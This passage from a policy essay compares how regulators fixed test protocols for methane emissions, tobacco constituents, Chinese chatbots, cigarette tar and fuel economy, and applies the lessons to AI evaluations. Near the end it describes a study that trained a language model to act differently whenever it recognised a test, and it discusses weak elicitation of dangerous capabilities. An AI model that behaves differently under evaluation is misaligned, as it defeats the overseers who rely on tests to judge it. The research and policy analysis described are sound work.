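- In November 2014, EPA abolished these provisions but created new temporary ones for 2015, for companies facing new measurement requirements, according to the consultancy ALL4 (2014).
- EPA allowed temporary methods again for 2016, after another revision of the rule (EPA's *Q829. What are the Subpart W BAMM provisions for reporting year 2016?*).

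EPA therefore extended the original exemption twice in its first year, then kept it available on request for three more years. The last two rounds are easier to defend because they covered requirements that were new.

The exemption shrank. Companies had to state in their reports when they used a temporary method, so EPA could track its use. The table draws on two EPA reports titled *Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems*, one from 2013 and one from 2014, and gives emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

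| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities reporting | 1,880 | 2,164 |
| Facilities using a temporary method | 54% | 24% |
| Total emissions | 225 | 224 |
| Emissions from preparing and reworking fractured gas wells | 7.6 | 2.9 |

Among onshore producers, use of temporary methods fell from 74% to 15%. By 2013, every company needed EPA's approval to use one, which probably explains much of the fall.

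The total hardly changed, but the two figures are not comparable because EPA changed how it converts methane to carbon dioxide between the two reports. It had counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it raised that factor to 25. In 2013, methane accounted for 74 of the 224 million tonnes. At the old factor, it would have accounted for 62 million, and the total would have been about 212 million. Using the same factor for both reports, emissions fell by about 6%, even though more facilities reported.

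The fall for fractured wells is much larger, and its cause is harder to identify. The share of companies using a temporary method for these wells fell from 64% to 23%, so some of the decline may come from the change in methods. But in October 2012 a federal rule also began requiring companies to capture or burn the escaping gas, which could have reduced actual emissions. EPA could not tell how the temporary methods had affected the 2011 figures, because companies had used them in different ways and for different inputs. It could have found out by having a sample of companies calculate one year's emissions with and without the temporary methods, a check similar to the one the added parasites provided in the water survey.

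Later totals are no easier to interpret. EPA's *Subpart W 2019 Industrial Profile* (2020) gives 341 million tonnes for 2019, about 50% more than in 2013. But the 2019 total includes the pipelines and compressors that gather gas from wells, which companies did not have to report in full in 2013.

A company could also follow the prescribed method exactly and still report the wrong emissions. In 2011, the largest source of emissions apart from burning fuel was a type of gas-powered valve controller. Companies counted these devices and multiplied the count by a standard emission factor, so a company that repaired its leaking controllers would have reported the same emissions as before.

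Aircraft and satellite measurements showed more methane than companies had reported. EPA could not have discovered this gap from the companies' own reports, however long it collected them. In 2024, EPA revised the reporting methods to help close the gap, according to Waste Advantage's *The EPA Announces Final Rule to Cut Methane Emissions*. The new rule makes companies report large leaks that outsiders detect.

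The improved method may not be in use long enough to show whether it works. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries and suspend it for most oil and gas operations until 2034 (*Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025). In February 2026, it postponed the deadline for 2025 reports to October 30, 2026, and put off deciding on the rest of the proposal (Federal Register notice, 2026).

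### Tobacco: 20 constituents out of 93

Congress required more tobacco testing than laboratories could do. A 2009 law required manufacturers and importers to report the amount of every harmful or potentially harmful constituent in each of their tobacco products, starting on June 22, 2012. The FDA, which had to decide which constituents counted, published its list of 93 on April 3, 2012, eleven weeks before reporting was due to start.

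The FDA had done some checking first. It proposed 96 constituents, but dropped three after a contract laboratory could neither repeat results from 1960 nor find the chemicals in the smoke of current products. FDA official Holman (2013) described this in *Testing & Reporting Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents (HPHCs) in Tobacco Products*.

That spring, the FDA warned in draft guidance, *Reporting Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents in Tobacco Products and Tobacco Smoke* (2012), that contract laboratories might not be ready for so many orders and that some could not yet test for everything on the list. The FDA therefore promised not to enforce the full duty against companies that reported on a shorter list of 20 constituents. It chose constituents that had well-established test methods and represented several families of chemicals. Cigarette makers had to report 18 of them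 in smoke, while makers of smokeless tobacco had to report nine. Large companies had until September 2012 and small ones until December.

The guidance recommended a method without requiring it. It suggested that a machine smoke each cigarette in two ways, one gentle (much like the official tar test of 1967) and one intense. It also suggested that laboratories repeat most measurements seven times, and those for nicotine and carbon monoxide 20 times. The FDA told companies to report which smoking method they had used and how much their results varied, so readers would at least know why two figures differed.

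This was a sensible stopgap, and Congress had given the FDA until April 1, 2013 to issue binding rules on testing. That September, Holman told a tobacco science conference that there were still no testing requirements, only recommendations. In April 2026, the binding rules had still not replaced the guidance, which remained a draft, and the FDA was enforcing reports on only the 20 constituents.

In April 2026 the FDA added 18 constituents to the list, including diacetyl and propylene glycol, partly because its authority now extends to e-cigarettes. It had proposed them in August 2019, along with a nineteenth that it dropped for lack of evidence (Federal Register (2026)). The list now has 111 constituents, according to FDA (2026), and the agency has proposed three more. None of the 18 is on the short list, so the share of listed constituents that companies must report in practice has fallen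 from 22% to 18%.

A manufacturer applying to sell a new product may have to report more constituents, and the FDA says the longer list shows applicants what its reviewers will focus on. But for products already on sale, the stopgap has lasted fourteen years.

The exemption may have helped to prolong the lack of tests that made it necessary. A company that reports on all 20 constituents has nothing more to do, while one that leaves any out becomes liable for the full list. Companies therefore have a strong reason to test for the 20 and no reason to pay a laboratory to develop a test for a twenty-first. Under the reporting-first position, a duty to report should create demand for better tests, but here the regulator removed most of that demand to make the duty workable.

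### China: pass marks within seven months

China moved much faster. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment for any public AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. For the method, they refer to 2018 state rules for online services in general, so companies had to assess their services without a test designed for chatbots. Regulators had nevertheless registered 64 services by the end of 2023.

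On February 29, 2024, a national standards committee known as TC260 published a technical document, Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service. It tells companies to write their own banks of test questions and sets minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 kinds of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
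| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 31 risks range from subversion and discrimination to the theft of trade secrets. The last test stops a company from passing the second one with a model that refuses everything. In April 2025, China published a national standard with much the same approach, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that needs to register a chatbot has little reason to ignore it.

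The committee probably did not learn much from companies' reports, although on dates alone this looks like a success for the reporting-first position. It had circulated a draft with similar tests in October 2023, eight weeks after the duty began, and few companies can have completed an assessment by then. The assessments are not public, so it is hard to check how much the committee learned from them.

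The method also has a large gap, because each company writes its own questions and the pass marks don't adjust for their difficulty. Suppose two companies submit the same model. One asks bluntly for forbidden material, gets 97% acceptable answers, and passes. The other disguises its requests, as a real user might, gets 85%, and fails. Officials can make up for this by asking their own questions, and the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were doing so.

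A model can also pass by chance. One that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail the second test, but in a random sample of 300, it has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 285, which is enough to pass. If a company could draw five separate samples and report the best, the chance would rise to about 40%. A sound protocol would have to limit the number of tries or require the company to report all of them.

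The tests also mostly cover what a chatbot says, especially about politics. They do not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. It is much easier to judge whether a model refused a question than to judge how much it could help an expert.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Common method at the start | Did anyone measure the error? | What the regulator needed the results for | Outcome |
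|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptosporidium* | Yes, but weak | Yes | To decide which utilities needed more treatment | Better method and a new rule within ten years |
| Oil and gas emissions | Yes, with exemptions | Not for the temporary methods | To inform later policy | Exemptions shrank, but accuracy remained in doubt |
| Tobacco constituents | Recommended, for 20 of 93 | Companies reported how much results varied | To compare products and inform later standards | Still 20 constituents after fourteen years |
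| Chinese chatbots | No | Not publicly | To decide which services could register | Pass marks within seven months, with questions written by companies |

A legal deadline does not explain the differences. The FDA missed Congress's deadline for its testing rules by more than a decade, and EPA took far longer than Congress intended to start testing pesticides for hormonal effects. But California produced its cannabis method only seven months after its deadline.

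A better explanation is whether the regulator had to make a decision that depended on the results. EPA could not assign a utility to a treatment category without a test that worked at a single site, so it had to fix the weakness in the first method. Chinese officials had to decide which chatbots to register and wanted pass marks. The FDA, by contrast, could continue its work without knowing how much of the other 73 constituents each cigarette contained.

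Two cases from outside the four fit this explanation. No factory loses its permit over the figure it reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, and California never set a disengagement rate that self-driving cars had to meet. Neither mandate produced a protocol. But the explanation was fitted to a handful of cases after the fact, and cannabis fits it less well. Unreliable labels created the pressure for a common method there, and no official needed the THC figure to decide whether a batch could be sold.

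Regulators who need to make a decision will adopt a test method, but not necessarily a good one. China's test gives every applicant a pass or a fail, but there is no published evidence that passing means much. EPA was in a better position because it had measured the error in its first method, so it knew which questions it could answer with the early data and which would have to wait for a better test. The temporary greenhouse gas methods had no such check, so nobody can say how much of the early change in reported emissions was real, even though companies disclosed when they used those methods.

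This narrows the reporting-first position's prediction. Early reports can lead to a sound method if the regulator measures how inaccurate they are and needs better reports to do its job. Collecting reports for a long time is not enough by itself.

### Whose practice becomes the rule

Companies that report early may also influence the method that follows. By the time a regulator writes a protocol, these companies have staff, equipment and years of results tied to their own way of testing, and they know far more about it than the regulator does.

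Several of these cases show signs of this. Industry groups asked EPA to reconsider its temporary methods for oil and gas, and EPA extended them. The FDA chose its 20 constituents largely because laboratories could already measure them. When California stopped counting disengagements, it adopted a replacement that manufacturers had suggested. In each case the companies had a reasonable argument, and the rule required less of them than it might have.

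For AI, the main evidence is CSIS's finding that the state laws that passed mirror industry practice. The order of events fits this finding. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising, among other things, to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. The state laws later made some of the companies' usual practices compulsory, such as writing and publishing a safety framework. Provisions that would have restricted companies more tended to be removed. For instance, an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have legally required companies to withhold dangerous models, but the final version does not include that requirement.

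The similarity does not prove that legislators copied the companies, though. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which governments and companies influenced each other. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws came from President Biden's executive order. Many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and vice-chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Companies may also have adopted safety frameworks partly because they expected laws to require them. Some provisions went beyond what companies had promised. California's law protects whistleblowers, which the Seoul commitments do not, and Illinois added compulsory audits over a trade association's objections.

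Legislators also copied one another. After California settled on the milder final version of SB 53, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it, which CSIS attributes to a possible "lock-in effect". The bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 in Congress centers on the same main requirements and would block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passes it, requirements that took shape in 2025 could apply nationwide.

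How much this matters depends on how good the companies' practice was. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In a separate rating of companies' risk management, the best company scored 34%. A law based on such companies' existing practice could still improve the weakest of them, but it would require little new from the rest.

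So far, the laws have copied the companies' paperwork but not their tests, which differ from one company to the next. The influence of early reporters has therefore not yet produced any protocol.

Loose reporting could still affect the protocol indirectly, through rules that refer to accepted practice. Suppose four of five developers allow their models one attempt at each practice network, and the fifth allows ten. If a law requires only what most of the industry does, one attempt is enough, and the fifth developer is spending money its competitors save. The EU's Code of Practice is less exposed to this problem than California's SB 53 because it calls for more than accepted best practice.

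## How a fixed protocol holds practice in place

A protocol can stay in use long after people know it is faulty. The American tar test for cigarettes had official backing for more than forty years, and American fuel-economy standards still depend on test procedures from 1975.

### How lock-in happens

Lock-in does not require anyone to believe that the old protocol is the best one. Suppose the cocoa law adopts Laboratory A's weak acid as the official way to measure lead. The acid extracts only 60% of the metal, so a powder with 25 micrograms per kilogram reads 15 and escapes the warning at 20. Chemists soon point this out, but by then several things have happened:

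1. The law depends on the test. The threshold of 20 now means "20 by the weak-acid method", or about 33 micrograms of actual lead.
2. Sellers design their products for the test. One discovers a way of roasting the beans that binds the lead more tightly, so the acid extracts less of it. The reading falls, but the amount of lead does not.
3. Past data depend on the test. Ordinary powder has averaged 12 for ten years. With a strong acid it would average 20, and contamination would seem to have risen by two-thirds overnight.
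4. Nearly everyone involved gains by keeping the test. Sellers whose powder reads 15 would have to print warnings, laboratories would have to buy new equipment, and officials would have to defend the change in court. Buyers would benefit from a better test, but few of them know that the test exists.

Each year of use adds to the products and records that a change would upset.

### Cigarettes: how a machine came to define "low tar"

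In the late 1950s, American cigarette brands competed by advertising low tar figures, a contest that became known as the "tar derby". There was no standard test, so the figures were not comparable. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, ended the contest in 1960 by getting manufacturers to drop the claims.

The Commission changed course in March 1966 and told the major manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine figures if they made no health claims and used a machine test called the Cambridge Filter Method. It adopted one detailed protocol the following year. Most public health officials at the time believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer, according to the Commission's later account in the Federal Register (2008).

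The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) traces these settings to tobacco industry researchers, who chose them arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare cigarettes. Nearly all cigarettes at the time were unfiltered and similar in size.

No known test could reproduce human smoking, and the Commission never thought its machine did. It settled for a uniform test that would let smokers compare brands. Different laboratories could carry out the same test, but nobody had shown that a brand with half as much tar as another on the machine would also give a smoker half as much.

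### How ventilated filters lowered the readings

Manufacturers reduced the readings largely by cutting tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine draws on the cigarette, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Bigger holes, or more of them, give a lower reading from much the same tobacco.

Suppose half of each puff is air that enters through the holes. The machine's 35-millilitre puff then contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke from the tobacco. A smoker who covers the holes and takes a 50-millilitre puff gets 50 millilitres of smoke, nearly three times as much. Smokers can easily cover the holes by accident. David Burns, the monograph's senior editor, told CancerNetwork that the holes were exactly where smokers' lips or fingers could block them, whereas the machine left them open.

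Other design changes took advantage of other details of the protocol. The machine stops 3 millimetres short of the paper that wraps the filter, so a longer wrapper ends the test sooner. The machine also puffs at fixed intervals, taking about eight puffs from a cigarette that burns down in eight minutes. Faster-burning paper could reduce that to six, though a smoker can puff more often.

Smokers were addicted to nicotine, so when they switched to a brand with a lower rating, they tended to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs until they got their usual dose. Scientists call this compensation. Cigarette smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly constant ratio, so smokers who restored their nicotine intake also restored their tar intake.

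The companies expected this. A 1961 Philip Morris memo discussed smokers' attempts to maintain their nicotine intake. Manufacturers had also found that people stopped buying cigarettes that actually delivered less, so they designed ones that would test low and still satisfy a smoker who drew harder. A 1975 company study of real smokers found that Marlboro Lights delivered as much tar and nicotine as ordinary Marlboros.

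The official figures still improved. The average cigarette sold in the United States went from 21.6 milligrams of tar in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Only 2% of cigarettes were "low tar" in 1968, which by convention meant 15 milligrams or less, but more than 85% were by 2008, according to the Commission's July proposal in the Federal Register (2008). As with the 20% THC line for cannabis, a small change at the boundary could be worth a lot to a seller. Reducing a brand's reading from 16 milligrams to 15 would have had a negligible effect on health but made it a low-tar cigarette.

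### What the National Cancer Institute found in 2001

The National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. The Commission's test gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar they would inhale, or even which of two brands would give them more. Surveys that measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, had found little or no relationship between smokers' cotinine levels and their cigarettes' ratings.

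However, several studies since the late 1960s had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. But these smokers often cared more about their health and may have been more likely to quit later. Many of the studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which can mislead. Suppose a man switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones and inhales as much tar as before. Compared with someone who smokes 25 regular cigarettes, light cigarettes will seem to have helped him, although switching did not lower his risk.

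Two large American Cancer Society studies, begun more than twenty years apart, were harder to reconcile with a health benefit from cigarettes rated lower in tar. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with far lower ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked.

The ratings probably did harm as well as failing to help. Many worried smokers switched to light brands when quitting would have reduced their risk. The test was only one reason companies failed to develop safer cigarettes. They had experimented with filters and catalysts that removed particular poisons, but they could not advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous.

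### Why the Commission waited until 2008

By 1983, researchers had reported that smokers of low-rated cigarettes did not take in less nicotine. The Commission did not withdraw its support for the test for another 25 years, though no statute prevented it from doing so sooner. It had never required companies to publish tar figures. The companies had agreed among themselves to print them in advertisements, and in its 1966 guidance the Commission had only assured them that this was generally lawful.

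The main difficulty was the lack of a replacement for the old test. In 1994, the Commission and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to gather experts on the problem. In 1997, the Commission proposed changes based on the experts' advice. Cigarette companies defended the existing method, while public health agencies asked the Commission to wait for a broader scientific review. The Commission requested that review in 1998 and received it in 2001 as a monograph, which explained what was wrong with the old test. In 2008, scientists still had not agreed on a new one.

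The Commission admitted that it lacked the expertise to design a test, and had spent years urging Congress to give the job to a scientific agency. In 2008 it decided to stop waiting for Congress. Its endorsement was also undermining its own advice, because it told smokers not to trust the numbers while advertisements described the same numbers as "by FTC Method".

A lawsuit may have added to the pressure. SCOTUSblog's *A second blow to tobacco appeal* noted at the time that the July proposal came while a case about "light" cigarettes was before the Supreme Court. Philip Morris had told the court that the Commission required companies to disclose tar figures from a government-mandated test. The Commission denied requiring this.

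Of the 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported it and seven opposed it. All four major cigarette manufacturers were among the opponents. They argued that consumers were used to the ratings after forty years, and that the Commission should keep the test until it had a better one. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby in which each company would choose its own method.

The Commission withdrew the guidance on November 26, 2008. Companies could still publish tar figures, but they would have to show that a figure was not misleading, as with any other claim. The FDA's 2012 guidance on harmful constituents still included a smoking method much like the old one.

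### Fuel economy: a standard tied to 1975

Congress deliberately made the fuel-economy test hard to change. The 1975 law required manufacturers to double the average fuel economy of new cars by 1985, and legislators worried that companies might meet that target through easier tests. EPA therefore has to test passenger cars with the 1975 procedures or with ones that give comparable results. The U.S. Code also fixes the weights of the test's two parts at 55% for city driving and 45% for highway driving.

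EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) describes how dated these tests had become. The city test imitates a commute in 1960s Los Angeles. The highway test has a top speed of 60 miles per hour because the national limit was 55 when EPA designed it. Neither test accelerates a car by more than 3.3 miles per hour per second, because the laboratory rollers of the time could not handle more. Both tests run at 75 degrees Fahrenheit with the air conditioning off.

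By 2006, about 28% of American driving was faster than 60 miles per hour, and only about a fifth took place between 70 and 80 degrees. Cars therefore used more fuel on the road than the tests suggested, and drivers complained that they could not match the figures on the window sticker.

The law lets EPA use different procedures for the sticker. EPA first corrected the sticker figures for 1985 models, by subtracting 10% from the city result and 22% from the highway result. Starting with 2008 models, it used a new calculation that included results from three more tests, which cover fast and aggressive driving, air conditioning and cold weather. It also subtracted 9.5% for effects that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as hills and wind. On average, the new calculation lowered city figures by about a further 12% and highway figures by about 8%.

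Suppose a car gets 30 miles per gallon on the city test and 40 on the highway test. Its combined result is 1 / (0.55/30 + 0.45/40), or 33.8. The table shows how this car's figure changed, assuming the 2008 calculation affected it as much as it affected the average car.

| Method | City | Highway | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance test | 30 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Window sticker, 1985 to 2007 models | 27 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
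| Window sticker, 2008 models | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.8 |

The government credits the manufacturer with 33.8 mpg, while the buyer of a 2008 model sees a combined figure of about 26 on the sticker. If EPA used the sticker method for compliance too, the car's official rating would fall by nearly a quarter. Every standard would become much stricter unless officials lowered it to match. No single adjustment would be fair to all manufacturers, because the 2008 method reduced city figures for hybrids by 20% to 30%, and a company that sold many hybrids would lose more than one that sold none.

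### Small changes to the test become disputes about money

Under the original law, a manufacturer that missed the standard paid $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. A company that sold a million cars and missed by half a mile per gallon owed $25 million, so manufacturers had reason to fight over even minor changes to the test. Congress cut the fine to zero in 2025, but companies still have to report their averages.

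In 1979, General Motors and Ford complained that changes to EPA's test procedures since 1975 had lowered their results. An appeals court told EPA in 1982 to work out an adjustment, and in 1985 EPA awarded the manufacturers retroactive credits. The GAO (1985), which audits the government for Congress, found that EPA had not exceeded its authority over the test, but advised the agency to use formal procedures for future changes.

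Four consumer and conservation groups then sued, because EPA had corrected for changes that hurt the manufacturers but not for one that helped them. A car becomes more efficient as its parts wear in. In 1975, most test cars had done about 4,000 miles. To save money, EPA later let companies reuse cars that had done up to 10,000. The D.C. Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1987) that EPA had to correct for the higher mileage as well.

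The full court split evenly on whether the groups had the right to sue, and in September 1988 it vacated the decision that had kept the ruling in force, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1988). By then the argument over how to reproduce the 1975 results had lasted nine years, and almost none of it had addressed whether the 1975 test was any good.

A car that burns no petrol has no miles per gallon, so the Department of Energy sets a factor that converts an electric car's electricity use into an equivalent amount of petrol. It revised the factor in 2026 through an interim rule, *Petroleum-Equivalent Fuel Economy Calculation*. In June, EPA told manufacturers to use the resulting lower fuel economy values for model year 2026, according to DieselNet's *US DOE reduces CAFE fuel economy values for electric vehicles* (2026). An electric car's official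 fuel economy therefore fell although the car had not changed. The comparability rule limits how much EPA can change the standards by altering the test, but it does not keep the conversion factor fixed.

### The case for a fixed protocol

A fixed protocol makes results comparable. In its 2006 rule, EPA called its laboratory tests a "common yardstick". EPA and the manufacturers were testing more than 1,250 models a year under the same conditions. Road measurements would be more realistic, but a difference between two cars might then come from the drivers or the weather.

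A fixed protocol also makes the results easier to enforce. EPA can repeat a manufacturer's test and expect the same result, as California can when it retests cannabis. Without a fixed protocol, a company facing a large fine could argue that its own method was just as good. Companies also have less room to choose a flattering test. Apple's self-driving cars appeared to improve enormously when the company redefined the disengagements it counted, which could not have happened under a common definition.

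A fixed test also restrains the regulator. In *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit explained that the comparability rule prevents EPA from changing the strictness of the standards "through a backdoor". A government that wants cars to use less fuel has to raise the standard openly.

These are good reasons, but most of them also applied to the tar test. It gave a consistent series of figures for decades, and companies could not choose their own puff size, yet its readings stopped matching what smokers inhaled. A fixed test is useful only as long as a better reading usually means a better product.

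The fuel-economy test has mostly met this condition. EPA considered the old sticker figures generally useful for comparing cars, even though they were too high. Drivers do not seek a fixed daily amount of petrol, so they do not cancel out an efficient engine as smokers cancelled out a ventilated filter. The test still distorted some comparisons. Suppose one car scores 50 miles per gallon in the city and another scores 25. If the 2008 method lowers the first by 25% and the second by 12%, they score 37.5 and 22, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.7.

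Car manufacturers also designed for the test when they could. EPA uses the same city test to measure exhaust pollution, and it found that manufacturers often built emission controls to work under the test conditions while neglecting other kinds of driving. In response, it added a cold-weather test in 1992 and tests for aggressive driving and air conditioning use in 1996.

Outside measurements exposed the faults in both protocols at about the same time. Cotinine and similar measurements had undermined the tar ratings by 1983, and EPA used data from cars on the road to justify its first correction to the fuel-economy sticker in 1984. EPA could act quickly because it had engineers, a test laboratory and a law that let it change the sticker without changing the standard. The Federal Trade Commission had outside evidence at least as damaging, but it had no expertise in testing and no alternative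 figure to give smokers.

### Separate tests for compliance and for the public

The window sticker is the clearest example of using one test for compliance and another for public information. It gave buyers more realistic figures without reopening the legal argument over what manufacturers were required to do. The 2008 revision also cost less than it might have, because its three extra tests already existed for measuring pollution.

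The drawback is that a car has two official figures, and few buyers know about the higher one. Correcting the sticker also removes some of the pressure to fix the compliance test, since drivers were the most likely to complain. The compliance test gave manufacturers little reason to improve their air conditioners, for example, because it is run with them off.

Regulators later dealt with part of that problem by giving credits for technologies whose savings fall outside the two standard tests. According to a litigation document in the ToxicDocs archive, a technology must produce measurable and verifiable savings in real driving to earn a credit. The credits let regulators keep the old tests despite inventions whose savings those tests cannot measure, but each credit requires a new argument about how much the invention saves.

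### Waivers

A waiver lets a company depart from the official test when the test cannot measure its product fairly. A manufacturer can apply to the US Department of Energy for a waiver from an appliance-efficiency test if a design feature makes the test impossible to carry out, or makes the result so unrepresentative that it would mislead buyers. The manufacturer normally proposes another method, and the department publishes the request and invites comments.

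For example, the department's test for washing machines specified how much cloth to wash in a drum of each size, but its table stopped at 3.8 cubic feet. Whirlpool wanted to sell larger machines, and in 2006 the department granted it a waiver with an extended table. Several competitors later received similar waivers. In 2012, the department added the larger sizes to the test.

When the department grants a waiver, its rules commit it to amending the test so that nobody needs the waiver any more. Waivers are therefore a way to revise the test as well as to allow exceptions to it. Without that commitment, waivers could accumulate until companies were again using different methods.

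However, waivers correct errors in only one direction. A manufacturer will apply for one if the test makes its product look worse than it is, but has no reason to report a test that makes it look better. No cigarette company would have asked for a waiver because the machine left its cigarettes' ventilation holes uncovered. The regulator or an outsider also has to be able to start the process, so that errors in the manufacturer's favor can be caught.

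### Expiry dates

When EPA introduced the 2008 stickers, it set an expiry date for general use of a simpler method. Manufacturers needed time to build facilities for the extra tests, so for model years 2008 to 2010 they could estimate a car's new figures from its old city and highway results. Two cars with the same old city result received the same correction, even if one had a much less efficient air conditioner. The full method became compulsory from model year 2011, although companies could keep using the simpler one where it met EPA's criteria for giving nearly the same answer.

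The temporary methods for oil and gas emissions also had expiry dates, but EPA kept extending those dates. The sticker rule had an advantage because it already contained the permanent method and the date companies had to start using it. An expiry date is much weaker if officials still have to invent the replacement. If the 1966 tar guidance had expired after ten years, the Commission would have had to review the test in 1976, but it might well have renewed the guidance for lack of anything better.

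EPA also committed to evaluating the new sticker method every several years, for example every five. The method stays in force unless someone acts, so the burden of proof is on people who want to change it. An expiry date would shift that burden to people who want to keep it.

### Running old and new methods side by side

If laboratories use both methods on the same products for a while, they can learn to convert old results into new ones. In the cocoa example, a year of tests with both acids would show that ordinary powder reading 12 by the old method reads 20 by the new one. Researchers could then correct the earlier records, and nobody would mistake the jump for new contamination. The comparison would also expose the seller with the special roasting process, whose powder's reading would rise by more than two-thirds.

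EPA tried something similar when it changed its test fuel. The original fuel contained no ethanol, but most petrol in the United States now contains about 10%. Ethanol has less energy per gallon than petrol, so cars travel less far on a gallon of the mixture. In 2014, EPA began requiring manufacturers to use the mixture in pollution tests while keeping the old fuel for fuel-economy tests. It expected to be able to calculate a correction from the two sets of results by 2015.

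The correction depends on how strongly a car's fuel economy responds to the energy in its fuel. In 1986, EPA set this response at 0.6, meaning 1% less energy reduces fuel economy by 0.6%. Modern engines respond more strongly. Suppose the new fuel has 3% less energy, and a car that got 30 miles per gallon on the old fuel gets 29.1 on the new one, a response of 1.0. A correction based on 0.6 would raise its result only to about 29.6, so the manufacturer would lose 0.4 miles per gallon because of the fuel.

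EPA tested eleven cars itself instead of using the manufacturers' results, discarded one, and in 2020 proposed a combined factor of 0.81. Car manufacturers and ethanol producers replied that the true value was close to 1.0 and that EPA had tested too few cars. Some suggested that it use the manufacturers' data, as it had first planned. EPA adopted 0.81 in 2024 and answered their detailed criticisms in two paragraphs. In June 2025, the Fifth Circuit struck the factor down as unreasonable and poorly explained.

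Choosing one side's factor over the other's would have changed the strictness of the standards by only about half a percent. EPA still had no valid correction for the new fuel more than eleven years after announcing it, even though manufacturers had been testing with both fuels for much of that time.

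## Whether these lessons carry over to AI evaluations

Like the cannabis growers and pesticide makers in the earlier episodes, AI developers hold most of the evidence about their products, benefit from reassuring results, and either choose the outside testers or decide what those testers may see. But AI models differ from chemicals and cars in ways that affect how well a test can work, and these differences do not all favour the same position.

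### The shared problem with reassuring results

An AI developer can stop inviting a tester, much as cannabis growers could switch laboratories. Outside testers mostly rely on companies to volunteer access to unreleased models, so they "have to stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers who used to get weeks to study a model now get days. They often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap too low for large tests. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but most outside testers cannot.

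A report of "no dangerous capability found" is a non-detect, and its value depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how much elicitation can matter. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to the test software, which had not enabled two settings. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning as it plays, and the other condenses long conversations.

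The next model showed a similar gap. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. The standard setup cost more ($26,000 against $19,000), so a bigger budget does not explain the higher score.

OpenAI looked for the missing settings because a low score made its model look bad. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, since that result makes the model look safe.

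### No sample with a known amount of danger

A chemist can add lead to clean cocoa powder and check how much of it a test detects. EPA could correct its weak *Cryptosporidium* test because scientists had added known numbers of parasites to water. To do the same, AI testers would need a model they already knew could help an amateur make a weapon, and they could prove that conclusively only if an amateur had made one with its help.

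Researchers can create partial substitutes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal workings so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Because they had planted the hidden behaviour, they knew what their technique should uncover. But a planted behaviour may be easier to uncover than one that arose by accident, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a biology test measures danger correctly.

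The lack of a reference sample is most serious for the method-first position, because for the worst dangers, waiting for a protocol with a known error could mean waiting indefinitely. It is also a problem for the reporting-first position, since the early drinking-water reports led to a sound rule only because somebody had measured the error. It is least serious for the open-method position, because a developer can combine several imperfect tests in one argument and a reviewer can challenge each one.

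### Models change after the test

The amount of lead in a tin of cocoa stays the same after testing, but an AI model's behaviour can change. Developers update their models often, and Bisconti and Galisai note that further training on users' feedback alters a model's behaviour over time. People may also be able to do more with an unchanged model as others build tools around it. In a post for METR (2026), an organiser of a large biology trial warns that such tools could take months to appear, long after the developer's pre-release tests had ended.

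Repeating every test after every update would cost too much. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what a developer can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing, and to define in advance which changes require a full reassessment. This fits the open-method position, whose supporters already want audit findings to expire when the facts change. A fixed test would also be useful. If a developer reran the same short test after each update, a sudden jump in the score would be a reason to investigate, even if the test measured danger poorly.

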